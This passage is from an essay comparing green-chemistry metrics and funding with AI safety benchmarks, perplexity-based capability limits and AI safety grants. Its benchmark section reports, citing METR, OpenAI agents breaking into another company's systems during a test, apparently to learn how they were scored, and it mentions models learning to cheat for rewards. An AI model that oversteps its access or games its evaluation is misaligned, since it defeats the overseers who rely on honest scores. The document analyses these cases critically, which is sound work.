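Some repairs widen what the measure covers. Benison and Payne's *Manufacturing mass intensity* extends PMI to other materials that a factory needs, including those for cleaning the plant. Life-cycle assessment goes further by estimating environmental effects, such as carbon emissions and water use, across a product's whole supply chain. It can show that a few kilograms of one ingredient do more damage than a tonne of another. But Turner (2026), in *Evolution of metrics in pursuit of sustainable API development and manufacture*, says full assessments are often too slow, complex and expensive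 for a drug whose process is still changing. A rough estimate is probably more useful than a precise one that comes too late to affect the decision. Turner's employer, AstraZeneca, has built a simplified assessment that chemists can use themselves, and Turner reports that it already influences which routes they choose.

Other repairs adjust the target for difficulty. A complicated molecule takes more steps to make than a simple one, so a single limit on waste would be unfair to chemists who make complicated molecules. Roschangar and colleagues allow 26 kilograms of waste per kilogram of drug for each unit of complexity, which is roughly one step that helps build the molecule. The marketed drugs in their data had an average complexity of 5.9, which allows about 154 kilograms of waste per kilogram of drug. Their actual waste averaged 156 kilograms, and six of the twelve drugs met their targets.

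This gives chemists the threshold that the twelve principles lack. The threshold is not demanding, because the allowance is based on what the industry already does. The researchers also had to raise the allowance from 19 to 26 kilograms once they counted waste more fully. It fits only ordinary small-molecule drugs. Three products made by unusually solvent-heavy methods, typical for proteins and carbohydrates, reached only 4 to 20 percent of the target.

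Another weakness of basing the allowance on the route is that a longer route may get a larger allowance. Merck's *Green chemistry programs and initiatives* describes a tool that instead calculates a target PMI from the structure of the drug molecule, so chemists cannot loosen the target by choosing a roundabout synthesis. Neither kind of target accounts for toxicity.

The ChlorTox scale does. It compares each substance with chloroform, whose dangers are well known:

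ChlorTox = (hazard of the substance ÷ hazard of chloroform) × mass of the substance used

Adding up the results for every substance gives the total risk as an equivalent weight of chloroform. Ten grams of something half as hazardous as chloroform count as five grams of chloroform. The scale still depends on a judgement about how to weigh a burn against a cancer risk, but a chemist can no longer improve the score by swapping a mild solvent for a slightly smaller amount of a very dangerous one.

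Nowak and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could do these calculations. They gave a version of ChatGPT the publications on the scale, a database of about 700 substances, and recipes from a student textbook. On the first five recipes, it needed five to eight prompts per recipe to reach the right answer. It misread numbers, used data from other substances, and assumed without saying so that some chemicals were harmless or present in negligible amounts. With better prompts, it got five of the next eight recipes right on the first try. In two of the other three, it left out some of the chemicals.

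Current models are far better at this kind of task, so the error rate is out of date. The kind of error still matters, because leaving out a chemical always makes a process look greener. The researchers also worry that a model asked for a general verdict on greenness would reflect companies' publicity as well as the science. A more capable model would not solve this problem, because chemists have not agreed on what the right verdict would be.

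### When a safety score measures capability

AI researchers mostly measure safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Even a safety benchmark with a sensible name and sensible questions can mainly reward a model's general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to test whether a benchmark does this.

They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they calculated the weighted combination on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models, and they used it as each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then compared the models' ranking on that benchmark with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 percent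 means the two rankings are in the same order, zero means they are unrelated, and minus 100 percent means they are in reverse order.

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers correctly about long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 89 percent |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82 percent |
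| TruthfulQA | It does not repeat common misconceptions | 81 percent |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79 percent |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally when making decisions | 33 percent |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to defeat its refusals | −31 percent |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | −50 percent |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67 percent |
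| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88 percent |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. The researchers judged this against the average correlation between capability benchmarks, which is about 68 percent. That standard is a little harsh, because any one test tends to correlate better with a blend of tests than with another single test. If the blend accounts for 71 percent of the variation, a typical capability benchmark should correlate with it at about 84 percent. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close even to this higher figure. The finding about ETHICS is also more credible because one of the researchers, Dan Hendrycks, had helped create that benchmark.

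A property that correlates highly with capability can still be valuable. People are better off, for example, with a model that does not repeat misconceptions. But developers will get most of that improvement anyway as their models become more capable, and a company that presents it as the result of safety work is safetywashing. Ren and colleagues describe a case involving BBQ, a test of social bias. In half of the test, the text states the answers to the questions. BBQ's creators included that half only for comparison, and scores on it correlate with capability at 77 percent, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

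Sometimes the scoring rule itself rewards the wrong thing. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always says it is 60 percent sure, while another is right 95 percent of the time and always claims to be certain. Only the first is well calibrated, but the second gets a better Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.24 while the second scores 0.05, because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. Across language models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 96 percent, compared with only 20 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

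The negative figures deserve as much attention. More capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 may count as less safe than its GPT-2, because GPT-2 could not design a weapon. In the language of chemistry, the hazard has grown. Progress on such a benchmark is harder to mistake for a general gain in capability, because making the model bigger worsens the score.

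### What newer studies found

The models in that study are now more than two years old, but later work has largely confirmed the problem and added to it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests with the same label ranked the models in a similar order. Capability tests usually did, but tests of refusal, bias or recognition of unsafe content often did not, and some pairs produced nearly unrelated or even opposite rankings. A company can therefore choose the test that suits its model, much as a chemist can choose among greenness scores. Weak agreement does not prove that the tests are bad, since "bias" may cover several different things.

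Sharing a format predicted agreement between two tests' results about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. Models that did well when another AI graded their free-form answers tended to do well on other tests graded that way, whatever the subject.

Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell from the text. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

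Some scores reward a model for doing nothing useful. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which shows a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each was safe. About 53 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" finds all of these and is right 53 percent of the time. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the two figures:

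F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Averaging the success rates on safe and unsafe records would have given the program 0.5, the same score as guessing.

Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. This means a developer can also raise a model's score for refusing harmful requests by making it refuse more requests of every kind. Yet 24 of the 40 agent benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) test only safety.

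A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and rates them safer the less of each task they complete, so a model that tries to help a criminal and fails gets some credit. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on this test. Llama-3.1-8B scored safest, but it is a small model that wrongly labeled 96 percent of the harmless records in R-Judge unsafe. They did not test how much of its AgentHarm score came from inability, but a customer who chose it for that score might find it less capable than expected.

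Wang and colleagues nearly drew a false conclusion from their first seven models, where those that did better on AgentHarm did worse at recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64). Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Most product announcements compare only a handful of models, so they can easily show a pattern that doesn't hold more generally.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety made agents less vulnerable by more than gains in general capability would predict. Researchers can therefore make progress on safety that is separate from capability, and a good measure should be able to detect that progress.

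Even a good benchmark loses its value if developers train on it, as Kutasov and colleagues found with their test scenarios. Models may also try to learn how they are being scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, describes OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test, apparently in large part for this purpose.

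### Limiting models by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a measure of capability as a limit. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for perplexity as a shared measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's figures would help competitors see where it stood. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their plan would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

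Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any later training. For each word or piece of a word, the evaluator takes the probability *p* that the model gave to what actually came next. Then:

Loss = average of −ln *p*

Perplexity = e raised to the power of the loss

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

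A limit on perplexity is closer to Kletz's limit on stocks of dangerous liquid than to a safety benchmark, because perplexity does not show whether a model is safe. The limit would hold down the hazard until developers understood it better. It has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of chips, and perplexity would reflect many of those gains.

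Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which now contributes much of what models can do. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A model with lower loss can even score lower on the index. In the figures listed by the Japanese news site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149.

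A company that reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this may be the more dangerous path. The worry is reasonable, because a model can learn to earn its rewards by cheating. Similarly, chemical companies could move waste to their suppliers, where a measure that covered only the companies' own factories would miss it.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a limit on perplexity would at best halve the speed of progress. That might still be worthwhile, but it would not be the stopping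 point Pachocki wants.

Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare OpenAI's 0.76 with a figure from Anthropic. Changes in how a company trains the model or formats the test can shift the result too. A limit would give companies an unusual incentive to make their models look worse at prediction than they are. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would bring in outside evaluators. Altman and Brockman's essay doesn't mention any outside body to check the results.

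### Checks for an evaluator

A funder, regulator or customer who receives a safety score can apply the following checks without having designed the test.

| Check | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Ask which hazard the score covers, and look for hazards it leaves out | Hydrogen fluoride does not appear in ibuprofen's atom economy |
| Fix the starting point and the list of what counts before anyone measures | The same drugs had an E factor of 15 or 156 |
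| Look for work that has moved outside the measure | Suppliers make nearly half the waste; reinforcement learning adds capability without lowering loss |
| Calculate how closely the score follows general capability | ETHICS and TruthfulQA mostly rewarded more capable models |
| Work out what a useless system would score | Always answering "unsafe" beat five real models |
| Require a measure of usefulness beside the safety score | Timid or incompetent models can look safe |
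| Compare several tests of the same property, in different formats and on many models | Safety tests with the same label disagree, and a pattern across seven models vanished at 18 |
| Test on material that developers have not seen | Training on test-like scenarios did not improve behaviour on separate audits |

The last check can conflict with the need to settle what counts. OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to test on private code, because a model may already have seen anything public, but outsiders then can't compare or verify the results. An independent evaluator could solve both problems by keeping one secret test and running it on every company's models. To compare perplexity, the evaluator would also need to measure loss per character, since companies split text into pieces differently. The companies would have to give the evaluator access to models fresh from pretraining, which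 they rarely show to anyone.

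## Paying researchers to change direction

Design rules and measures achieve little unless people work on the problems they point to. A funder usually tries to draw researchers to those problems with a targeted call, setting money aside for a topic and inviting proposals. Some applicants change their plans because of the money, while others were going to do the work anyway. The funder can't tell from the list of grants how many of each it has paid for.

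The best evidence on paying researchers to change direction comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs open competitions, in which scientists can propose almost any project, and targeted calls, which have stated objectives and their own budgets. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses records of both to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch to a slightly different topic.

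### The price of a new topic

NIH staff told Myers that they design targeted calls largely to fill gaps in what the agency funds, though requests from Congress also influence them. The calls therefore tend to cover topics that scientists have neglected. This makes them a fairer test of whether money can redirect research than calls on fashionable topics, which would attract applicants whatever the size of the grant.

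To measure how far a call would take scientists from their existing work, Myers compared its text with their earlier papers. The comparison relied on an algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. For each topic, the algorithm gives a document a weight:

Weight = how heavily the document uses the topic × √(1 ÷ how common the topic is across all documents)

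Similarity = the sum, over all topics, of the weight in one document × the weight in the other

The rarer a shared topic is, the more it adds to the score. If both documents cover two topics equally and one topic is 100 times rarer than the other, the rarer one adds 100 times as much.

The online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* illustrates the scale with a real paper, a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Its authors' average next project would be about as similar to it as a study of a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus in the same species. A project one standard deviation closer would resemble a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. One that was one standard deviation further away would resemble work on a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses, and even that would look like a small change to an outsider.

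Myers examined more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. The scientist applied in about 1 of every 1,800 pairings. Similarity affected whether scientists applied far more than money did, and its effect was concentrated among the closest matches. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

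The effect of money is harder to isolate, because scientists know that a large budget also attracts rivals. Myers therefore first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the budget and the similarity. Myers then added up those chances to get the number of rivals each scientist could expect, and estimated the effects of budget and similarity again with expected competition held constant. Without this correction, scientists appear much less interested in money than they are. Even with it, one standard deviation of similarity changed the chance of applying three to six times as much as one standard deviation of budget.

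The elasticity in the paper's title compares the two effects:

Elasticity = effect of 1 percent more money on the chance of applying ÷ effect of 1 percent more similarity

*The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides (Myers, 2023), puts the elasticity of scientists' choice of topic with respect to funding at about 0.1. A funder would therefore have to offer about 10 percent more in expected funding for scientists to accept a topic 1 percent less similar to their past work.

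A separate comparison also suggests that changing topic is a burden for scientists. If it weren't, they would move to the targeted calls until these paid no better than the open competitions. But targeted awards were about 8 percent larger in their first year than open awards in the same research area, and about 20 percent larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Myers also finds that applications to targeted calls were more likely to win, although raw success rates in another sample from the same paper were slightly lower for targeted calls (47 percent against 50). Part of the premium may compensate scientists for other things they dislike about targeted calls.

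Myers found no sign that funders who pay this premium get worse science. Targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones, in journals of similar standing, and winners kept to their new research direction afterwards. The premium may even pay for itself, because the scientists who apply to targeted calls appear to be more productive. Publications are a crude measure of value, but funders need not assume that redirecting scientists wastes their talent.

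A larger worry is that scientists will change their proposals more than their research. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared descriptions of projects funded by the European Union and the NIH with the resulting papers. Strategic funding clearly changed which projects the funders supported, but had a more moderate effect on the published results. A funder that counts only the grants it has labelled as safety research will probably overestimate how much it has changed the research itself.

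In chemistry, these findings suggest that grants will produce better catalysts and solvents more easily than they will produce less toxic molecules. A chemist who already develops catalysts can look for one that makes less waste while staying close to familiar work. Learning enough toxicology to design a safer molecule is a much bigger change, and probably much more expensive to fund.

AI researchers could need less money to change direction than biomedical scientists, who often need new instruments costing more than $100,000 each. Many AI researchers can take their code, computers and mathematical training to a new problem, although their reputations and years of specialised knowledge are still tied to the old one.

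### What funders paid for in green chemistry

Public funding for green chemistry began in 1991 with EPA grants for cleaner syntheses. EPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic chemistry, ran a joint programme, Technology for a Sustainable Environment, from 1995 into the 2000s. Neither programme gave the field secure funding.

The funding proved insecure in 2012, when the EPA withdrew a call for grant applications less than three weeks before the April deadline, according to Scientific American's *EPA Cancels Grant Applications for $20 Million Green Chemistry Program*. The four-year, $20 million programme, announced the previous December, would have funded two new academic centres to study the whole life of a material and design safer molecules. The centres would have brought together chemists, engineers, physicists and social scientists, which might have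 helped fill the gaps in knowledge that hold back safer design.

Research teams had spent months on their proposals. In more than 20 years in academia, Eric Beckman, a chemist at the University of Pittsburgh, had not seen a government agency withdraw a call for proposals so late. EPA said only that it needed to explore new research areas further and consider changes to its review process, and that it expected to reissue the call that summer.

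EPA's programme would have been worth $5 million a year, about 2 percent of what NSF's chemistry division alone was spending at the time (well over $200 million). Even so, Evan Beach, a green chemist at Yale, described it as potentially "one of the most significant sources of dedicated support for green chemistry". If he was right, most academic chemists could still build a whole career without applying for dedicated green chemistry funding, two decades after EPA's first grants.

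Cancelling a call for proposals also hurts the scientists who prepared to apply. Much of the work of changing direction comes before any funding, because they have to read a new literature, find partners and write the proposal. If the funder then backs out, they get nothing for that work and have reason to demand better terms next time. ARIA risked the same reaction from AI researchers when it cancelled the machine learning strand of Safeguarded AI, though unlike EPA it gave a detailed reason.

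Drug companies have kept up their support for longer, on a small scale. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *History* dates its grant programme to 2007, the year its members published a list of the green chemistry problems they most wanted solved. The Roundtable added small "Ignition Grants" in 2016. An academic who solves one of the listed problems has potential customers, and the companies can shift research this way without spending much. But they choose problems in making drugs, and the public may have different priorities.

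Congress passed the Sustainable Chemistry Research and Development Act in 2021 to coordinate federal agencies' work on research, incentives and training, but coordination doesn't fund laboratories. According to *How to Catalyze a Safer and More Sustainable Chemical Industry*, a summer 2025 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, a new chemical process often needs more than a decade to get through demonstration, commercial launch and scaling up, and no mechanism exists to support it for that long. Government contracts, subsidies and tax incentives for innovation in chemistry had mostly disappeared, with a few exceptions such as sustainable aviation fuel. The essay also predicted that the Trump administration would slow work on the federal plan for sustainable chemistry.

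The same essay describes a case in which the US government did spend heavily, to create a domestic supply of synthetic rubber during the Second World War. The government paid for research, got competing companies to work together, guaranteed loans and revenues for building plants, and signed contracts to buy the rubber. An industry grew up within a few years. Chemists and their employers evidently can change direction quickly when someone pays for the factory and the product as well as the research. But the war made this spending politically possible, and the government was asking for a new capability. Nobody has spent on that scale to replace chemicals that already sell well.

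Nanotechnology shows that even a generously funded programme can fail to follow through on safety. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, launched in 2000, coordinated federal research funding and gave private investors enough confidence to build an industry. It included the idea of "Safe-by-Design", under which developers would assess health and environmental risks in advance, but never fully put it into practice. A funder that wants safer products has to make safety a condition of funding, because a strong industry will not necessarily make them otherwise.

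### The money behind AI safety

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million over five months, with more available if enough good proposals arrived. It listed 21 research directions and offered support ranging from credits for using commercial models to start-up money for new organisations. Applicants began with a statement of only 300 words, so newcomers unsure about changing topic could take the first step with little effort.

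The British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public, private and philanthropic partners. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million and access to computing power. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is larger, at £59 million, but it now aims to verify critical software, so less of the money will go towards changing the models themselves.

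These three commitments total roughly $150 million over several years. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of training one leading model from scratch in the hundreds of millions. Coefficient Giving makes other safety grants, so outside funding is higher than this total, but outside funders cannot match what the laboratories spend on capability. The laboratories' own safety budgets are harder to compare because safety work is often part of making a model that sells.

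But the grants are generous by academic standards. The median research grant at leading American universities is worth $300,000 and lasts three years (Myers and Tham, 2023, *Money, Time, and Grant Design*). A professor who could never train a frontier model might well change topic for £1 million and computing time. Such grants suit problems that researchers can study on small or existing models. They are much less useful for testing a new way of training large ones, which a design rule about pretraining data would eventually require.

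### Whose money produced the safety papers?

If these programmes have redirected the field, their names should appear in its papers. A study published in 2026 covers 55,794 papers accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. It used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, and 2,328 were classed as AI safety. It then searched the affiliations and acknowledgements in the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders.

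Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers. The next philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. Open Philanthropy therefore dominates philanthropic funding, but it is credited in only about 5 percent of the safety papers.

| | 2019 | 2026, without the year's last conference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers with full text available | 9 | 954 |
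| Linked to a listed safety organisation or funder | 5 | 150 |
| No such link found | 4 | 804 |

The share of papers with a link fell from more than half to 16 percent. Most of the growth happened outside the listed groups, since papers without a link account for 800 of the 945 added between the two years. The search missed an estimated 10 percent of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 percent. The list also includes the AI companies themselves. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers across all years, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, so philanthropic and public funders account for only part of the 150 linked papers.

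Supporters of these funders can read the figures as a success, because the funders paid for early work when few others would, researchers elsewhere found it interesting, and the subject no longer depends on them. If an effort to start a field succeeds, the founders' share of the work should shrink as the field grows. Acknowledgements would also miss much of the funders' influence. A student who took a safety course paid for by a foundation, then joined an ordinary university group, would probably not thank the foundation in a paper five years later. Figures based on conference papers also leave out reports, preprints and blog posts, where dedicated safety organisations publish a good deal of their work.

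But the figures would look the same if the funders had made little difference. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and safety's share of accepted papers grew especially fast between 2023 and 2024. By then, a large part of the field was working on language models, and companies wanted models that refused harmful requests and resisted manipulation. Myers's findings help explain why so many researchers could have joined in without special funding. Someone who already trained or tested language models could study how they misbehave without changing topics much. Language model products had moved the whole field closer to safety research, so researchers would have needed less money to switch.

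The evidence better supports the second explanation for the number of papers. Nine papers are too few to establish that funders led the field in 2019, and the later growth fits the arrival of commercial chatbots well. The funders may still have influenced which questions the newcomers took up, and citations could help settle this. The early grants probably shaped the field if unfunded papers rely heavily on earlier funded ones, but probably mattered less if unfunded papers mostly cite company reports and each other.

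Green chemistry had no equivalent of ChatGPT to bring its problems close to what most chemists were already doing, so its funders had to pay people to move into the field, with very little money. AI funders can attract researchers to safety as a whole more easily, so they have less reason to pay for work on subjects that are already crowded. At these conferences, 657 papers dealt with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and only 9 with control, which tries to stop a model from doing damage even if its training has failed. Much of the work on control may have appeared elsewhere, but funding one more paper will probably make more difference in control than in interpretability.

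### Whom to fund, and on what terms

Established researchers bring skill and students, but they have more to give up than newcomers if they move far from their past work. *Off the beaten path*, a study of why scientists enter new fields, cites evidence that after a leading life scientist dies unexpectedly, people from outside the field become more likely to enter it and to succeed. Prominent researchers may therefore hold back new approaches even when they mean well. A funder that relies on a subject's leading researchers to choose its grants could reinforce this. In a field as young as AI safety, those researchers may work at only a few organisations.

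Funders often suggest that longer grants encourage researchers to take risks. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American foundation, gave this reason when it extended its grants from five years to seven. Myers and Tham tested the idea by asking professors at 150 major American universities how an imaginary grant, with its size and length chosen at random, would change their work. Longer grants made only tenured professors, who could not easily lose their jobs, more willing to take on risky projects. A long grant does little to encourage risk-taking by junior researchers who still need quick results to get hired.

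The effects were small. Making a grant 15 to 30 percent larger or longer changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points, and professors would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. These are answers to hypothetical questions, and people may behave differently with real money. Still, they suggest that the terms of a grant matter mainly by affecting who applies. A funder who wants a risky new approach to AI safety would do better to find researchers who already want to try it than to hope that a seven-year grant will persuade cautious ones.

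The wording of a call matters too. Coburn observes in *Why researchers change direction* that biomedical funders who steer research usually steer it by disease, and that some diseases receive more money than others relative to the harm they cause. A call can also be too narrow. In American defence grants to small firms, winning an open competition led to more defence contracts, venture capital and patents. Winning a conventional competition on a specified topic had no effect on these outcomes but made the firm more likely to win another grant of the same kind. In its targeted calls, which did change scientists' direction, NIH rarely asks for one specific thing. During the Zika outbreak, for example, it included a Zika vaccine in a wider call for countermeasures against dangerous pathogens. A funder of AI safety could similarly name the hazard it wants to reduce and leave the method to applicants.

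With prizes, funders would avoid paying for failures, but they would have to define success in advance. Azoulay and Li (2020), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, give the example of Netflix, which offered $1 million for a better film recommendation system. More than 2,000 teams entered, and Netflix could rank them by a single measure of error. Few safety problems have a measure that good, and a prize for the best score on a flawed benchmark would encourage entrants to exploit its flaws. Prizes might suit narrower tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as proving that a piece of software meets a specification.

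Azoulay and Li argue that grants work best when nobody can specify the solution in advance and when society would gain much more from the result than a company could earn by selling it. A method that makes a chatbot more reliable for paying customers fails the second condition, because its developer will pay for it. A method that protects people who never use the product, or that every rival could copy for free, is a better candidate. The funder also has to predict what companies will do during the grant, which is difficult when the technology changes so fast, as ARIA found with the machine learning strand it cancelled.

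## Changing what journals and conferences ask of authors

While grants influence which projects researchers start, journals and conferences decide which finished projects count towards a career. The papers they publish also spread habits. Ingrid Mergelsberg, then head of process chemistry at Merck, said in the trade magazine GEN (*Embracing More Environmentally Friendly Practices Also Has Economic Benefits*, 2011) that widely cited papers still used chloroform and benzene, so drug chemists who followed the published recipes started out with the same solvents.

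Editors who want to change this can do three things that have already been tried in chemistry: start a journal for the new field, require authors to write a statement about hazards or benefits, or reject papers that break a rule.

### A separate journal

Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry launched the journal *Green Chemistry* in 1999. Its editors, Rowan and Ojeda Porras, credit it in *25th Anniversary Celebration of Green Chemistry* (2025) with helping to persuade the organisers of a leading research conference to rename the meeting from "Environmentally Benign Organic Synthesis" to "Green Chemistry". The journal grew from about 100 papers a year to more than 800. Academics who design cleaner reactions can now publish them where peers will value the cleanliness. Matus and colleagues had identified the lack of such recognition as a problem for careers.

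Lipshutz and Handa doubt that this changed chemistry more widely. They ask whether the new environmental journals have made chemists as a whole more environmentally conscious, and answer "at best, maybe, or more likely, no". They offer no data, but they published this view in *Green Chemistry* itself, a journal they have little reason to belittle.

In *The Outcomes of 25 years of Green Chemistry*, Steven Abbott, a solvent specialist, looked for data in the titles and abstracts of about 11,000 of the journal's papers. About a thousand had "ionic liquid" in the title. Ionic liquids are salts that melt at low temperatures, and chemists called them green largely because they hardly evaporate. They have found specialist uses but have not replaced ordinary solvents on a large scale. Only 230 abstracts, about 2 percent, mentioned life cycles. Abbott estimates that the papers took 30,000 person-years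 of work and cost more than $1 billion, and he sees little benefit at any scale that matters to the planet.

Abbott calls this a personal view, and a count of words in abstracts can't show what factories later did with the research. But the ionic liquids are still a useful warning. A specialist journal rewards work that its reviewers regard as green, so hundreds of papers can rest on a mistaken idea of what is green.

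Chemists who publish in such journals do use hazardous solvents less often. *How do you (dis)solve a problem like methylene chloride?* (Sherwood, 2025) compared how often papers reported reactions in dichloromethane, a common solvent suspected of causing cancer. Articles in *Green Chemistry* averaged one or two such reactions, compared with twelve in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*, though medicinal chemists make long series of new compounds and so report more reactions of every kind. Across the seven journals in the survey, reactions in dichloromethane were as common in 2023 as in 2020. The greener journals may mostly have attracted chemists who already avoided the solvent.

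### The Green Foundation box

Since December 2024, authors have had to include a "Green Foundation box" with every manuscript they send to *Green Chemistry*. The editors will not consider a paper without one. According to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The Green Foundation box*, authors of research papers must answer three questions in at most 140 words:

1. How does the work advance green chemistry?
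2. What is the specific achievement, in numbers or in words?
3. How could further research make the work greener?

People who write reviews and opinion pieces answer less demanding questions about the advances they discuss, why the subject is of wider interest, and its future. Peer reviewers see the box, and the journal prints the box if it accepts the paper.

Guinée and Vijver (2026) had to answer the softer questions for *Avoiding tomorrow's chemical mistakes today*, an article about a European framework for checking that chemicals are safe and sustainable before they reach the market. In their first answer, they say that the framework is advancing rapidly, that researchers, industry and policymakers are testing it, and that problems remain with methods and data. The abstract, printed just above, opens with almost the same sentence. In the second, they list the framework's three assessment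 methods and call poor data the biggest barrier, but don't explain why this is of wider interest. In the third, they promise a "three-step data strategy" without giving the steps. The box is accurate and frank about the framework's weaknesses, but it adds almost nothing to the abstract.

An opinion piece has no reaction to measure, so this is a lenient test of the rule. The sample boxes that the journal's staff and board members wrote for published research papers show what they hope to receive. One reports that a new procedure cuts the E factor by 82 to 99 percent compared with earlier ones. Another says that a titanium catalyst does less damage than the best existing one in five of nine environmental categories, so readers can tell that it has no clear advantage in the other four. But the first sample calls its method "cost-effective, safe, and sustainable" and gives no figures. Its answer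 to the third question is that the method will help chemists make drugs, which has nothing to do with making the method greener. If the editors accept that as a model answer, authors can satisfy the rule without measuring anything.

Rowan and Ojeda Porras explain what the box is for but report no effect on authors. Chemists fill in the box after finishing their experiments, so it can change how they describe that work but can't affect experimental design until their next project.

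In 2017, American Chemical Society (ACS) journals introduced a more specific requirement, that authors state any significant hazards in their experiments. In its announcement, quoted by the blog Chemjobber (2016), the society said it hoped to change how future generations of scientists think about safety. Chemistry World reported that a search of 600 articles from five publishers found 88 mentions of certain hazardous compounds, and only one mention carried a warning. Repeating this count on ACS papers from before and after 2017 would be a fairly easy way to measure the requirement's effect. More warnings would make laboratories safer for people who repeat the experiments, but would not make the experiments themselves less hazardous.

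### A rule about solvents

*Organic Process Research & Development* (OPRD), a journal for chemists who scale up reactions for manufacturing, went further in 2012. Its editor, Trevor Laird, announced that the journal would consider papers using "strongly undesirable solvents" only if the authors analysed the alternatives or gave a convincing justification. The examples included benzene, chloroform and carbon tetrachloride (quoted in Chemjobber, 2012). Laird also warned that authors who ignored environmental impact risked rejection.

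The drug companies in the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable had wanted such a rule, and Mergelsberg described it as a refusal to accept papers with benzene or chloroform. The actual wording is milder and probably better, because an outright ban would keep useful reactions out of print when nobody had yet found a safer solvent for them. The rule instead requires authors to look for one, and reviewers can judge how well they searched.

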